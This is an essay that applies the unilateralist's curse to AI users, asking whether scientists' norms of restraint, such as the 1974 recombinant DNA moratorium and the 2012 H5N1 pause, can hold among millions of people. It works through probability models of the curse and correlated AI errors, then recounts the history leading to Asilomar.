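# Can norms of restraint from small expert communities hold among millions of AI users?

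## The question and the argument

Scientists who work with a dangerous technique have sometimes agreed among themselves to stop using it for a while. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* announcing a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals. Two laboratories had just made such viruses, and the lead researchers on both studies signed. The American government agencies that fund this research also promised to keep to the pause, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). The signatories included the people most likely to do the next such experiment, and they were few enough that the letter, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012), lists them all as authors.

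AI tools reach people who are not on any such list. Someone who asks an AI model to help plan a laboratory procedure or search a program for flaws may have no colleagues in the field and may never have heard that its members once agreed to hold back. It is an open question whether restraint like the flu researchers' can hold among millions of such people.

Two other cases bear on the question. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Biologists protested but complied, and a meeting at Asilomar in California then worked out how the research could resume. Security researchers practise a narrower restraint called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maintainer, the person responsible for the project,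 and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. This delays publication without halting any research, and many of the people who follow the practice have never met.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) called for the biologists' moratorium (an agreed, temporary halt to a stated class of work) on 26 July 1974. The Asilomar meeting in February 1975 recommended replacing the halt with guidelines. According to *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), most of the work should go ahead under safeguards that matched the estimated risk, and only a few kinds of experiment should wait, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. News reports sometimes misdate the moratorium, and CIDRAP News passed on an account that placed it in 1975. The mistake may come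 from using one name for the whole process, from the call for a pause to the meeting that resolves it, as Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* does. The dates matter because the moratorium relied on voluntary restraint, while the guidelines were soon tied to research funding.

### What a deference norm is

A deference norm is a shared expectation that a person able to act alone will hold back when the group judges the act too risky. Setman and Kelly (2020) describe norms in general as social rules about what a community allows, requires or forbids, and note that these rules can influence behaviour without an explicit code.

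Norms persist partly because of what people expect of each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, a person follows a norm when she prefers to conform provided that others do, and believes that they will. A virologist who would like to publish first may be content to wait as long as she expects her rivals to wait. If she comes to expect that one of them will go ahead, her reason for waiting weakens, and if she then goes ahead herself, she confirms everyone else's doubts. Large numbers therefore make a norm harder to sustain, whatever people's character, because those who think restraint cannot hold among millions have less reason to practise it.

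A law differs from a deference norm in that the state punishes those who break it. American legislators proposed various legal controls on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell between a law and a norm, because the agency funded most of the work and could refuse money to anyone who ignored them.

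A technical barrier works whether or not the people it restrains agree with it. The NIH guidelines required some experiments to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. A researcher who thought the precautions absurd would still have had trouble spreading them. An AI model trained to refuse certain requests is a similar barrier, though a less reliable one.

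A person can defer to a group without obeying an authority. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, offer the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." A person may still believe the group is wrong, and say so, but refrain from the act. Berg had done roughly this before the moratorium. When another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected to an experiment he was planning, Berg was annoyed and did not quite believe in the danger, but he talked to colleagues and put the experiment on hold, as Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference*. Pollack worked at another institution and gave him no order.

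### The argument that such norms will not scale

Deference norms matter most in what Bostrom and colleagues call a unilateralist situation, where any member of a group can bring about or block an outcome, whatever the others think. Their example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one who expected little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues show that well-meaning people who judge independently in such situations will take harmful steps too often, because the most optimistic of them decides. The problem grows with the size of the group.

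AI may make some of these groups much larger, because it lets people without professional training or ties in a field do some of its work. These people can be called an AI-empowered public. The argument that deference norms will fail among them has five premises.

1. Where one act is enough to do the harm, restraint must hold for nearly everyone able to act.
2. Such restraint has held in small expert communities.
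3. It held there because of shared membership, reputation and peer contact, meaning direct exchange with colleagues who can question a plan before anyone carries it out.
4. AI gives the ability to act to many people without those ties.
5. Nothing else can make restraint hold among them.

If all five are true, then deference norms will not protect anyone from harms of this kind once the AI-empowered public can cause them.

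Premise 1 is close to a matter of definition. If one release of a pathogen is enough to start an epidemic, the restraint of a thousand people does not make up for one person who releases it. Whether a given act belongs to this class needs evidence, and many acts do not belong to it. A thousand careless bug reports burden a maintainer more than ten do, and the maintainer benefits a good deal if half of the senders learn to check their work first. The argument does not apply to additive harm of this sort, where partial compliance still helps, so it does not justify dismissing norms for AI users in general.

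The other four premises are empirical, and the support for them is uneven. The best documented is that restraint has held in small expert communities. The National Library of Medicine and Grace both state that scientists universally observed the 1974 moratorium, and Grace adds that nobody enforced it. The flu researchers promised a pause of 60 days, but it had lasted almost eight months when *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* appealed for the work to resume. But there are very few cases. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, called suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of" and could name only one earlier American example, the recombinant DNA moratorium. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, thinks that in most fields of science the same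 worries would have led to peer pressure to be careful, with no suggestion of a halt. According to Grace, the 1974 committee also kept its list of forbidden experiments short partly so that colleagues would accept it. These cases show that this kind of restraint is possible, but it is much harder to say whether it is reliable, even among experts.

Premise 3 is a claim about causes. If there were more disagreement on this subject, I would expect most of it to be about this premise.

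Grace credits the pause overwhelmingly to informal social pressure, and reports the astronomer Martin Rees's suspicion that the small size of the field made agreement easier. The scientists also had other reasons to comply. They feared legislation, a law professor at Asilomar alarmed them about liability, and most of them depended on NIH grants. Ron Fouchier, the lead signatory in 2012, also acknowledged worrying that governments would step in. With only two halts, each with several causes, nobody can say with much confidence which cause mattered most. Biologists kept to the moratorium before any funder had made the later guidelines a condition of support, which somewhat supports premise 3. But if money mattered most, AI users' lack of a funder matters more than their lack of a circle of colleagues, and the remedy would be quite different.

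So far, the evidence for premise 4 is mostly expert worry. *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) reports that biosecurity experts fear both accidental and deliberate releases. *DIY biology*, a forum post on amateur biologists, argues that the need for hands-on skill is a weaker barrier to risky amateur work than people assume. Neither source counts how many people can now do each kind of work.

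The recombinant DNA story itself offers a partial precedent. Berg's first experiments needed rare enzymes and considerable skill. About a year later, a student in his laboratory found an enzyme that made the process so easy that, as Berg told Grace, it "could literally be a high school science experiment". Leading scientists became much more concerned once less skilled colleagues could do the work, but the moratorium held. So an easier technique does not by itself break a norm. However, the newcomers of 1973 were largely biochemists with little training in handling microbes. They belonged to neighbouring fields and depended on many of the same funders, whereas under premise 4 the AI-empowered public lacks such ties.

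Premise 5 is the most ambitious, because a single counterexample would refute it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, contains a similar judgement about dangerous AI capabilities: "once such capabilities proliferate, containment becomes infeasible". This is an assertion about containment in general. It reflects how worried informed people are but doesn't show that they are right.

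Premise 5 could be false or beside the point in at least two ways. Newcomers might acquire the missing ties by joining a club or project whose members talk to each other, or some rule might work without ties. Bostrom and colleagues propose a rule that requires no communication, under which a person acts only if she judges that most of the people able to do the same thing would vote in favour. Someone working alone could follow this rule, but she must first realise that she is in a unilateralist situation. If she has never wondered who else could do this, or why they haven't, she will not think of imagining a vote. An AI tool could in principle prompt her to consider this, since she consults it before she acts. If the developer instead blocks the dangerous request, that may prevent the harm, but it does so through a technical barrier and leaves the norm no stronger than before.

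The argument concerns people who mean well or are careless. A well-meaning person has thought about the act and is more optimistic about it than everyone else. Someone careless has hardly thought about it and may be easier to reach, since he could learn something from a plain warning. Nobody expected deference norms to stop malicious people, who do not care whether the group thinks an act is too harmful. The US government dealt with them separately. In December 2011, a month before the flu researchers announced their pause, it asked the journals to publish only the main conclusions of the two studies, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported.

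### Whether norms can scale and whether they should

The five premises concern what can happen. They leave open whether it would be good for millions of people to defer to a group of experts. The two questions are easy to confuse, but whether a norm spreads does not show whether it does good or harm.

Bostrom and colleagues raise an awkward case themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. The moratorium of 1974 is a milder case. The scientists who called for it admitted that it would delay or even end some worthwhile research, and in Grace's judgement the dangers they feared turned out to be close to non-existent. They may still have been right to pause, given what they knew,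 but full compliance does not prove that a decision was good.

It is also unclear who belongs to the group. In 1974 the people who could do the experiments were nearly the same as those with the expertise to judge them, and critics already complained that a few scientists with an interest in continuing were deciding for everybody else. Bostrom and colleagues do not settle whether the imaginary vote should include only those able to act, everyone competent to judge, or everyone the act would affect. As AI tools spread the ability to act, the people who have it include more of those affected and a smaller share of experts. An amateur can then ask why she should defer to the professionals even if they know more about the risk, since she is also able to act and has had no say in the judgement.

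## How the number of actors changes what a norm must achieve

An amateur who asks why she should defer to the experts may mean well and may have thought hard about the risks. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use to derive the unilateralist's curse, everyone means well and has thought hard, and nobody leans towards action. The problem comes from the number of people who can act on their own judgement, so we can use the model to work out what a norm of restraint must achieve among forty people and among a million.

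### The curse in numbers

Suppose N people can each take some step, and it happens if any one of them acts. The step's true value for the common good, V*, is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*, but each person has an estimate equal to V* plus her own random error, and she acts if her estimate is above zero.

When V* is negative, a person acts wrongly only if her error is big enough to push her estimate past zero, which means that it must be larger than −V*. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the errors, meaning that F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Then F(−V*) is the probability that one person rightly holds back. Independent probabilities multiply, so all N people hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, and the probability that at least one of them acts is

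P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues mostly assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A V* of −1 describes a step whose harm is about as large as a typical mistake in judging it. One person has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging such a step worth taking. The chance that at least one person acts is 29% with two people, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten.

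More harmful steps are safer in this respect, because fewer people misjudge them. At a V* of −5, only one person in about 3.5 million does. The formula gives these chances that somebody acts:

| People able to act | V* = −1 | V* = −3 | V* = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.00003% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.0001% |
| 140 | over 99.9% | 17% | 0.004% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 25% |
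| 10 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 94% |

A field of 140 people hardly needs a norm against a step in the last column, because their separate judgements already keep the risk that someone takes it to 0.004%. If a million equally careful people can take the same step, the risk is 25%. Dangerous opportunities also recur, and if five separate steps like this came up, the chance that somebody would take at least one would be about 76%.

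The same formula also offers some reassurance, because the largest error in a group grows slowly with the size of the group, provided that the errors follow a bell curve. The chance of action reaches 50% at a V* of about −1.1 with five people and about −4.8 with a million. So a group 200,000 times larger has the same 50% chance of action when the step is a little over four times as harmful.

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the average estimate of many independent and fairly competent people tends towards the truth as their number grows. This does not prevent the unilateralist's curse, because the highest estimate, not the average, determines what happens, and the highest estimate gets worse as the group gets bigger. When any one person can block something good, the lowest estimate determines the outcome instead. In the Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr could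 return from the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused.

### How far the model's assumptions matter

If errors follow a bell curve, one five times the typical size almost never happens. Large errors may well be more common in judgements about an unfamiliar technology, since a person who has misread a protocol or trusted a false claim can be very wrong. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that rare disasters leave little data, so assessments of them depend heavily on the choice of model, and people reach very different views.

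Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed if very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. One standard example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, produces an error above 5 about once in 620 judgements when rescaled to the same standard deviation of 1, compared with once in 3.5 million for the bell curve. At a V* of −5, there would then be a 20% chance that somebody among the table's 140 people would go ahead, and it would be virtually certain that somebody among a million would. The reassuring entries in the last column therefore depend on an assumption about extreme misjudgements that nobody has checked for AI users.

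The curse disappears completely only if errors have an upper limit. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the same paper, prove that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless nobody could overestimate a step's value by enough to take it. If no error could exceed 4, a step with a value of −5 would be safe with any number of people. It is hard to see what could guarantee such a limit among strangers.

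If errors follow a bell curve and all million people underestimated every step by one unit on average, the chance that someone acts at −5 would fall from 25% to about 0.1%. If they overestimated by one unit instead, somebody would almost certainly act. A warning that made everyone somewhat more pessimistic could therefore do a great deal of good, even if it fully persuaded nobody. With fat-tailed errors it would do almost none, because around 950 of the million would still misjudge the step. I find this sensitivity more informative than any single figure in the table.

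The model also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. People who learn from the same sources don't, and AI may make mistakes even less independent, because many people can ask the same AI system the same question. If a million people shared exactly the same error, they would pose no more risk than one person.

Some evidence suggests that different AI models make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models came from different companies and have since been replaced by newer ones. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in a crowd.

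We can estimate how such correlations would affect the curse by treating each person's error as partly her own and partly common to everyone. With a million people and a V* of −5, a correlation of 0.2 lowers the chance that somebody acts from 25% to about 10%. A correlation of 0.77 lowers it to about 0.1%, roughly the risk from 5,000 independent people. On these figures, shared AI advice would remove most of the effect of having more people.

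But the 0.77 figure is for the models, and the people who consult them would match it only if they adopted the advice nearly unchanged. Spiro also looked for signs of AI influence on people's forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. No clear influence remained after accounting for people and models both moving towards the truth. This is weak evidence either way, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and skilled forecasters are among the people least likely to copy an AI model's answer.

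If correlation makes mistakes rarer, it must also make each one involve more people, because the expected number of people who misjudge the step stays the same. When anyone in the million goes ahead, it is usually one person if errors are independent, but about 200 people on average if the correlation is 0.77. This matters little if one act already does all the damage, but a great deal if each further act adds to it. And if the shared part of the error leans towards optimism, everyone's judgement is biased in that direction. All three of Spiro's models overestimated how often the answer would be "Yes", although that is different from underestimating danger.

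Asking a second model would help less than one might hope, because two studies suggest that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong, and more agreement between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

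### How reliable each person has to be

Under a deference norm, a person holds back even when she herself estimates that the step would do good. The risk then comes from people who break the norm out of conviction, carelessness or ignorance of it. If each of N people breaks it with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is close to Nq when Nq is small.

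Suppose the aim is to keep the chance of any defection at 1%. In a group of 40, about the size of the one that signed the flu researchers' letter, each person can then have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of defecting. In a group of a million, each can have only about a 1 in 100 million chance. If the million were as reliable as the 40, about 250 of them would defect.

A defection probability of 1 in 4,000 is demanding but believable for people who know each other and have signed something. I doubt that 1 in 100 million is believable, because people misread instructions, forget announcements and act on impulse far more often than that. A norm's record could not show that it was so reliable, either. To be 95% confident that the defection rate was below 1 in 100 million, an observer would have to watch a million people go through about 300 separate periods of restraint without a lapse.

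The risk also depends on how long the norm has to hold. If the 1% covers a 60-day pause, six such pauses in a row carry a risk of nearly 6%. A moratorium has an end date, or at least a meeting at which people can agree on one, but the risk from a technique that stays dangerous and available keeps accumulating.

Judging by these numbers, reducing N will often be easier than making people more reliable. If a technical barrier stopped 99% of the million from taking the step, the remaining 10,000 would each need a failure rate of 1 in a million. That is a hundred times less demanding, though still more than one can reasonably expect of strangers. How many people are capable of each kind of harm is a separate, empirical question.

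### Harms that add up and harms that don't

All of this concerns single-actor harm, where one person's act is enough. Bostrom and colleagues give a clear example. Until the late 1970s, it seems, only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. After that, the four governments could not make the mechanism secret again by staying silent.

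When harm is additive, as with pollution, a larger group does not need a higher rate of compliance. If 90% comply, they prevent about 90% of the harm, whether the group has forty members or a million. If half the factories on a river stop discharging waste, the river becomes much cleaner, whatever the other half do. Armstrong therefore treats pollution as more a problem of coordination than of unilateral action.

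Economists have studied a similar contrast for public goods, such as a city's defences, which protect people whether or not they helped to build them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished goods that depend on the sum of everyone's contributions from "weakest-link" goods, which depend on the smallest contribution. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city wall to illustrate both. If the defence depends on the wall's overall strength, every builder's effort counts. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the laziest builder. Varian shows that, when people differ in how burdensome they find effort, adding more people makes a system that depends on total effort more reliable. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome.

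Hirshleifer's own result sounds more hopeful. People contribute too little to most public goods because they can rely on others. This problem is milder in the weakest-link case, since a person who does less lowers the protection for everyone, including herself. He uses this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing her duty. An AI user who understood that a single release could start an epidemic would have a similar reason to hold back.

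However, that reason is strong only if she expects everyone else to hold back as well, because there is no point in building one stretch of a wall high if the next is low. Varian's analysis of two builders has a range of stable outcomes, from no effort up to the most that the less motivated builder would choose, and in each of them the two builders match each other's effort. Laboratory experiments support this. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, reports that groups that start off large never coordinate efficiently in such games. Weber obtained large, well-coordinated groups only by starting with small ones and adding entrants. Arno Riedl, an economist at Maastricht University, describes experiments in which groups of any size reached the best outcome once members could choose whom to interact with. High contributors shut out low contributors, who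 then learned to contribute more.

Neither method carries over easily to single-actor harm. Excluding a careless member from a club doesn't take away her ability to harm people, even those who refuse to deal with her. Growing a group slowly requires some control over who enters and when. Professional fields have some of that control through training and hiring, but the release of an AI tool may give many people the same ability at once.

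Even when one person is enough to cause harm, partial compliance can help if few people would otherwise go ahead. Take a million people and a V* of −5 again, with bell-curve errors. The expected number who wrongly judge the step worth taking is about 0.3. If 90% of the million hold back whatever they think, the chance that somebody acts falls from 25% to about 3%. At a V* of −3, the expected number is about 1,350. A norm that stops 90% of them still leaves 135, so the harm remains almost certain.

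This calculation overstates the effect of norms by assuming that optimists are as likely to comply as anyone else. People convinced that a step is harmless have the least patience with a rule against it. If the 10% who ignore the norm include everybody who misjudges the step, the norm achieves nothing. A norm's success depends on compliance among the few people who want to act, and a survey of a whole population's attitudes could easily miss them.

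### Talking it over

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a person who acts for the common good in a unilateralist situation should reduce her likelihood of acting alone to a level expected in advance to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three models for doing this, based on discussion, more cautious estimates, and deference. They designed these models for groups of any kind, so whether each one works in a large, anonymous group needs separate examination.

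The most natural course is for everyone able to act to share their evidence and reasoning. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that discussion takes time, that the people involved may be unable to identify each other, and that sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists debate whether to publish a recipe for a pathogen. People may also still disagree after they have heard everything. All of these problems get worse as the group grows. Forty people form 780 possible pairs for discussion, while a million people form about 500 billion.

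Still, a group can gain something without everyone conferring. Suppose that a million people formed 500,000 pairs, and that each pair acted only if the average of its two estimates was above zero. Averaging cancels part of the error. With independent bell-curve errors, the chance that at least one pair would take a step whose true value is −5 is about 0.00004%, compared with 25% when everyone decides alone. With the fat-tailed errors, though, about 200 pairs would still go ahead, because one person's very large error can outweigh a partner's sensible estimate.

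Shared deliberation also depends on the partners making different mistakes. Nearly everyone can use an AI model as a partner, but if all the users consult the same one, its errors do not cancel across the group. Spiro concludes that consulting all three of the models he tested is only marginally more informative than consulting one. So in a large anonymous group, shared deliberation fails as a common discussion but could survive as scattered conversations between people who think differently, so long as people have somebody to talk to.

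### Discounting one's own optimism

The second model, which needs no conversation, comes from auction theory, where bidders face a closely related problem called the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the right to drill for oil, the one with the highest estimate of how much oil there is tends to win, and that estimate is probably too high. According to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, three petroleum engineers argued in 1971 that this explained why oil companies had suffered low returns on offshore leases "year after year". A sensible bidder asks what the lease would be worth if her estimate were the highest, and lowers her bid accordingly, which is called bid shading.

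A person in a unilateralist situation can reason the same way. Her decision makes a difference only if nobody else would take the step, which means everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. She should therefore assume that she is the most optimistic person in the group, and act only if the step still looks good.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each person should be as the group grows, using a simple case. The true values of possible steps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do people's errors in estimating them. Each person acts only if her estimate exceeds a shared threshold, set to maximize the group's expected value. The best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Applied to a million people, the same formula gives about 4.9.

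This rule would work extremely well if everyone followed it. With a million people and a threshold of 4.9, the chance that anybody would take a step with a true value of −1 is about 0.2%, whereas without the rule it is practically certain. A step with a true value of +1 would still happen, because around 50 of the million would have estimates high enough to act and only one needs to. Size even helps here, because a large group can wait for exceptionally strong evidence and still take useful steps.

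The rule requires each person to estimate N, but only roughly. The best threshold is about 4.4 for 100,000 people and 5.3 for ten million, so being wrong by a factor of ten does limited damage. Overlooking the other people altogether is a far worse mistake. Someone who believes that only she and three friends can take a step will use a threshold of 1. If a million people each believed that, somebody would almost certainly take a step with a true value of −3. I think people who work alone with an AI model are likely to make this mistake, since they never see the others.

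In laboratory experiments, many people don't shade their estimates. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, found that experienced bidders behaved much as theory predicts in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven they bid too aggressively and lost money, although more rivals should have made them more cautious. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which people made offers to a seller. When a successful offer implied that the item was worth less, the average bid was 3.78, though bidders who fully allowed for this would have offered about 3. In a version without this effect, the average was 2.03, close to the predicted 2. So the participants could work out a good bid, but they neglected what winning implied about the item's value.

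Firms that bid repeatedly seem to do better. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites research that found companies' bidding in American federal auctions impressively rational. But companies can learn from their losses over many auctions, while someone about to do something irreversible for the first time has no such record.

The post mainly argues that the curse affects people who naively follow their own judgement, not everyone who acts alone. If everyone else were naive in this way, a rational person would notice that her choice matters only when all the others have stayed silent, conclude that she had probably missed something, and stay silent too. But if everyone reasons like this, they all stay silent whatever they believe. She can then learn nothing from their silence, so she may as well trust her own judgement. The solution is for each person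 with a favourable impression to act only some of the time, at random.

In the post's example, each of 15 people forms a favourable or unfavourable impression of a possible step, and each impression is right 75% of the time. Each person with a favourable impression should then take the step with a probability of about 15%. If the step is harmful, somebody takes it in about 43% of cases under this rule, compared with nearly 99% if everyone simply acts on a favourable impression. As the group grows, the 43% figure settles at about 42% and does not climb to 100%. A majority vote among the same 15 people would go wrong less than 2% of the time.

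These results look much worse than those for the threshold of 4.9 because people here receive only a yes or a no, so nobody can insist on exceptionally strong evidence. Real judgements lie somewhere between the two versions. In both, though, the method requires a kind of reasoning that few people do, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves think it will often be infeasible.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that if everyone has the same goals and the same kind of evidence, the best strategy they could all share is also stable: no one can improve the outcome by departing from it while the others follow it. Such a group would need no enforcement, but a million AI users do not have identical goals. The result is also weaker when the best strategy requires people to choose at random, because a person who chose without randomizing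 would make things no worse in expectation and so has no particular reason to randomize.

### Deferring without being persuaded

Under the third model, people keep their own beliefs but let the group decide. Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or procedure would cancel the curse. Bostrom and colleagues show this with a deliberately silly rule under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. It works reasonably well in their simulation of five people, since the tallest person is on average no more optimistic than the others. They then suggest three serious rules: follow existing institutions, hold a vote, and imagine holding one.

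Following existing institutions means obeying laws and customs that already discourage acting alone. These can be informal. In the early 2000s, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for dangerous content, though no law required it, after two studies that some people thought might help the makers of biological weapons. Armstrong argues that institutions of this kind already limit the curse in much of ordinary life. A researcher who sends a doubtful malaria drug on for further testing does little harm, because a long series of later tests is designed to find the side effects. By the same reasoning, he thinks the curse is most serious for rare catastrophes, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies.

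Bostrom and colleagues say that this rule works only where people can communicate and coordinate closely. That seems too strict once an institution exists. A stranger can obey a law without speaking to anyone else it binds, which makes this the rule best suited to a large anonymous group. But someone must first create the institution, and AI users may gain a new ability before anyone does. Laws also apply only within borders. If each country sets its own rules, the most optimistic country decides for all of them, so governments face the same curse.

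Under the second rule, people promote a majority vote among everyone able to act, and then accept the result. Voting is an excellent way to judge the step. At a V* of −1, five people who decide separately have a 58% chance of going wrong, but a majority of them goes wrong only 3% of the time, and larger groups do better still. However, someone would have to find the voters, which is impossible if nobody knows who they are. Everyone on the losing side also remains able to act after the vote, and in a group of a million, each of them must hold back with the same near-perfect reliability as before.

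Under the third rule, a person imagines the vote instead of taking part in a real one, so they can do it alone. Bostrom and colleagues expect this to help somewhat even when people predict others' views badly, as long as the most optimistic people realise they are unusually optimistic.

The difficulty in a large anonymous group is meeting that proviso. Suppose a woman knows only her own estimate, and it is favourable. In the simple case used for the thresholds above, her best guess is that the true value is positive and that most other people's estimates are too. She therefore imagines winning the vote and goes ahead, as she would have done without the rule. To get a different answer, she needs some evidence of what others think. She could notice that nobody has yet done something easy and apparently useful. A public statement by people who know the field is much clearer evidence. Anyone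 who read the biologists' letter of 1974 could infer how a vote among the relevant scientists would probably have gone. An announced moratorium can therefore guide people who had no part in making it, if they hear of it and think the views of those who announced it should count.

People who are able to act can use shading, the imagined vote or the rule about the tallest person without communicating with each other, though the last rule would require each person to know how tall the others are. Whether it is good for people to follow such rules is a separate question, because mavericks have often turned out to be right and it is unclear who should have a vote.

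People must recognise that they are in a unilateralist situation before they can apply the imagined vote, shading, or the other two serious rules as Bostrom and colleagues word them. In practice, though, someone who obeys the law out of habit, or who always shows her plans to a colleague, gets much of the benefit without having heard of the curse. A person working alone with an AI model may have no relevant law to follow and no colleague to consult.

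## The biologists' pauses of 1974 and 2012

In June 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and told the class about her research project. She and Berg planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in other animals, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, then put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher and one of the course's teachers, telephoned Berg to say he feared that such bacteria might escape and carry cancer genes into people.

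Berg argued back, then consulted colleagues, including the virologist David Baltimore, whose recollection Grace quotes. The two men talked all night, and Baltimore believes he advised against the experiment, because they thought the risk was small but could not argue that it was zero. Mertz gave up her part of the work within about a week, although it meant losing a promising thesis project.

Pollack later admitted that worrying had been easy for him because he did not need the technique, and that he would probably have found a reason not to worry if he had been using it. Berg noticed that others, too, readily saw risks in everyone's experiments except their own. This optimism makes the unilateralist's curse worse, so an outsider's objection is especially valuable.

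### From one objection to a worldwide pause

In 1972 Berg's group joined the DNA molecules but did not put them into bacteria. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found a much simpler method. Boyer described it that June at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of scientific meetings, and several listeners immediately pointed out the hazards. The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. A smaller majority voted to publish the request. The letter, written by the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, appeared in *Science* that September so that scientists who had not attended could learn of the concern.

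Meanwhile other researchers kept telephoning Berg to ask for materials. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, quotes his memory of these calls. A caller would describe "some kind of horror experiment", and when Berg asked whether he had thought about the risk, it would turn out he had not. These callers were careless rather than convinced that the work was safe. They heard Berg's doubts only because they needed materials from him.

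Contact did not always lead to restraint. John Morrow, one of Berg's own students, went behind his back to work with Boyer and Cohen on copying frog genes in *E. coli*. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, treats Morrow's and Mertz's experiments as catalysts for both the fear and the excitement that followed. Morrow and Mertz worked in the same laboratory under the same cautious supervisor, but they made opposite choices before any agreed rule existed.

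The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Eleven people signed the resulting call for a moratorium, including Boyer and Cohen, whose method had caused the alarm. They asked scientists to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They asked only for care in experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Some committee members had opposed any halt, on the principle that nobody should restrict inquiry. Baltimore wondered whether such a small group could bring about a moratorium, since there was no precedent.

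About 140 people from 16 countries came to Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. Most were molecular biologists, and around 15 were journalists. After three days Berg saw no consensus. On the last evening several lawyers, including the law professor Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt someone. Berg remembered some of the listeners turning pale. The organisers wrote their recommendations overnight and planned to present them as their own statement, without a vote, because they expected to lose one. When the biologist Sydney Brenner asked for a vote anyway, no more than five or six people opposed any part of the text.

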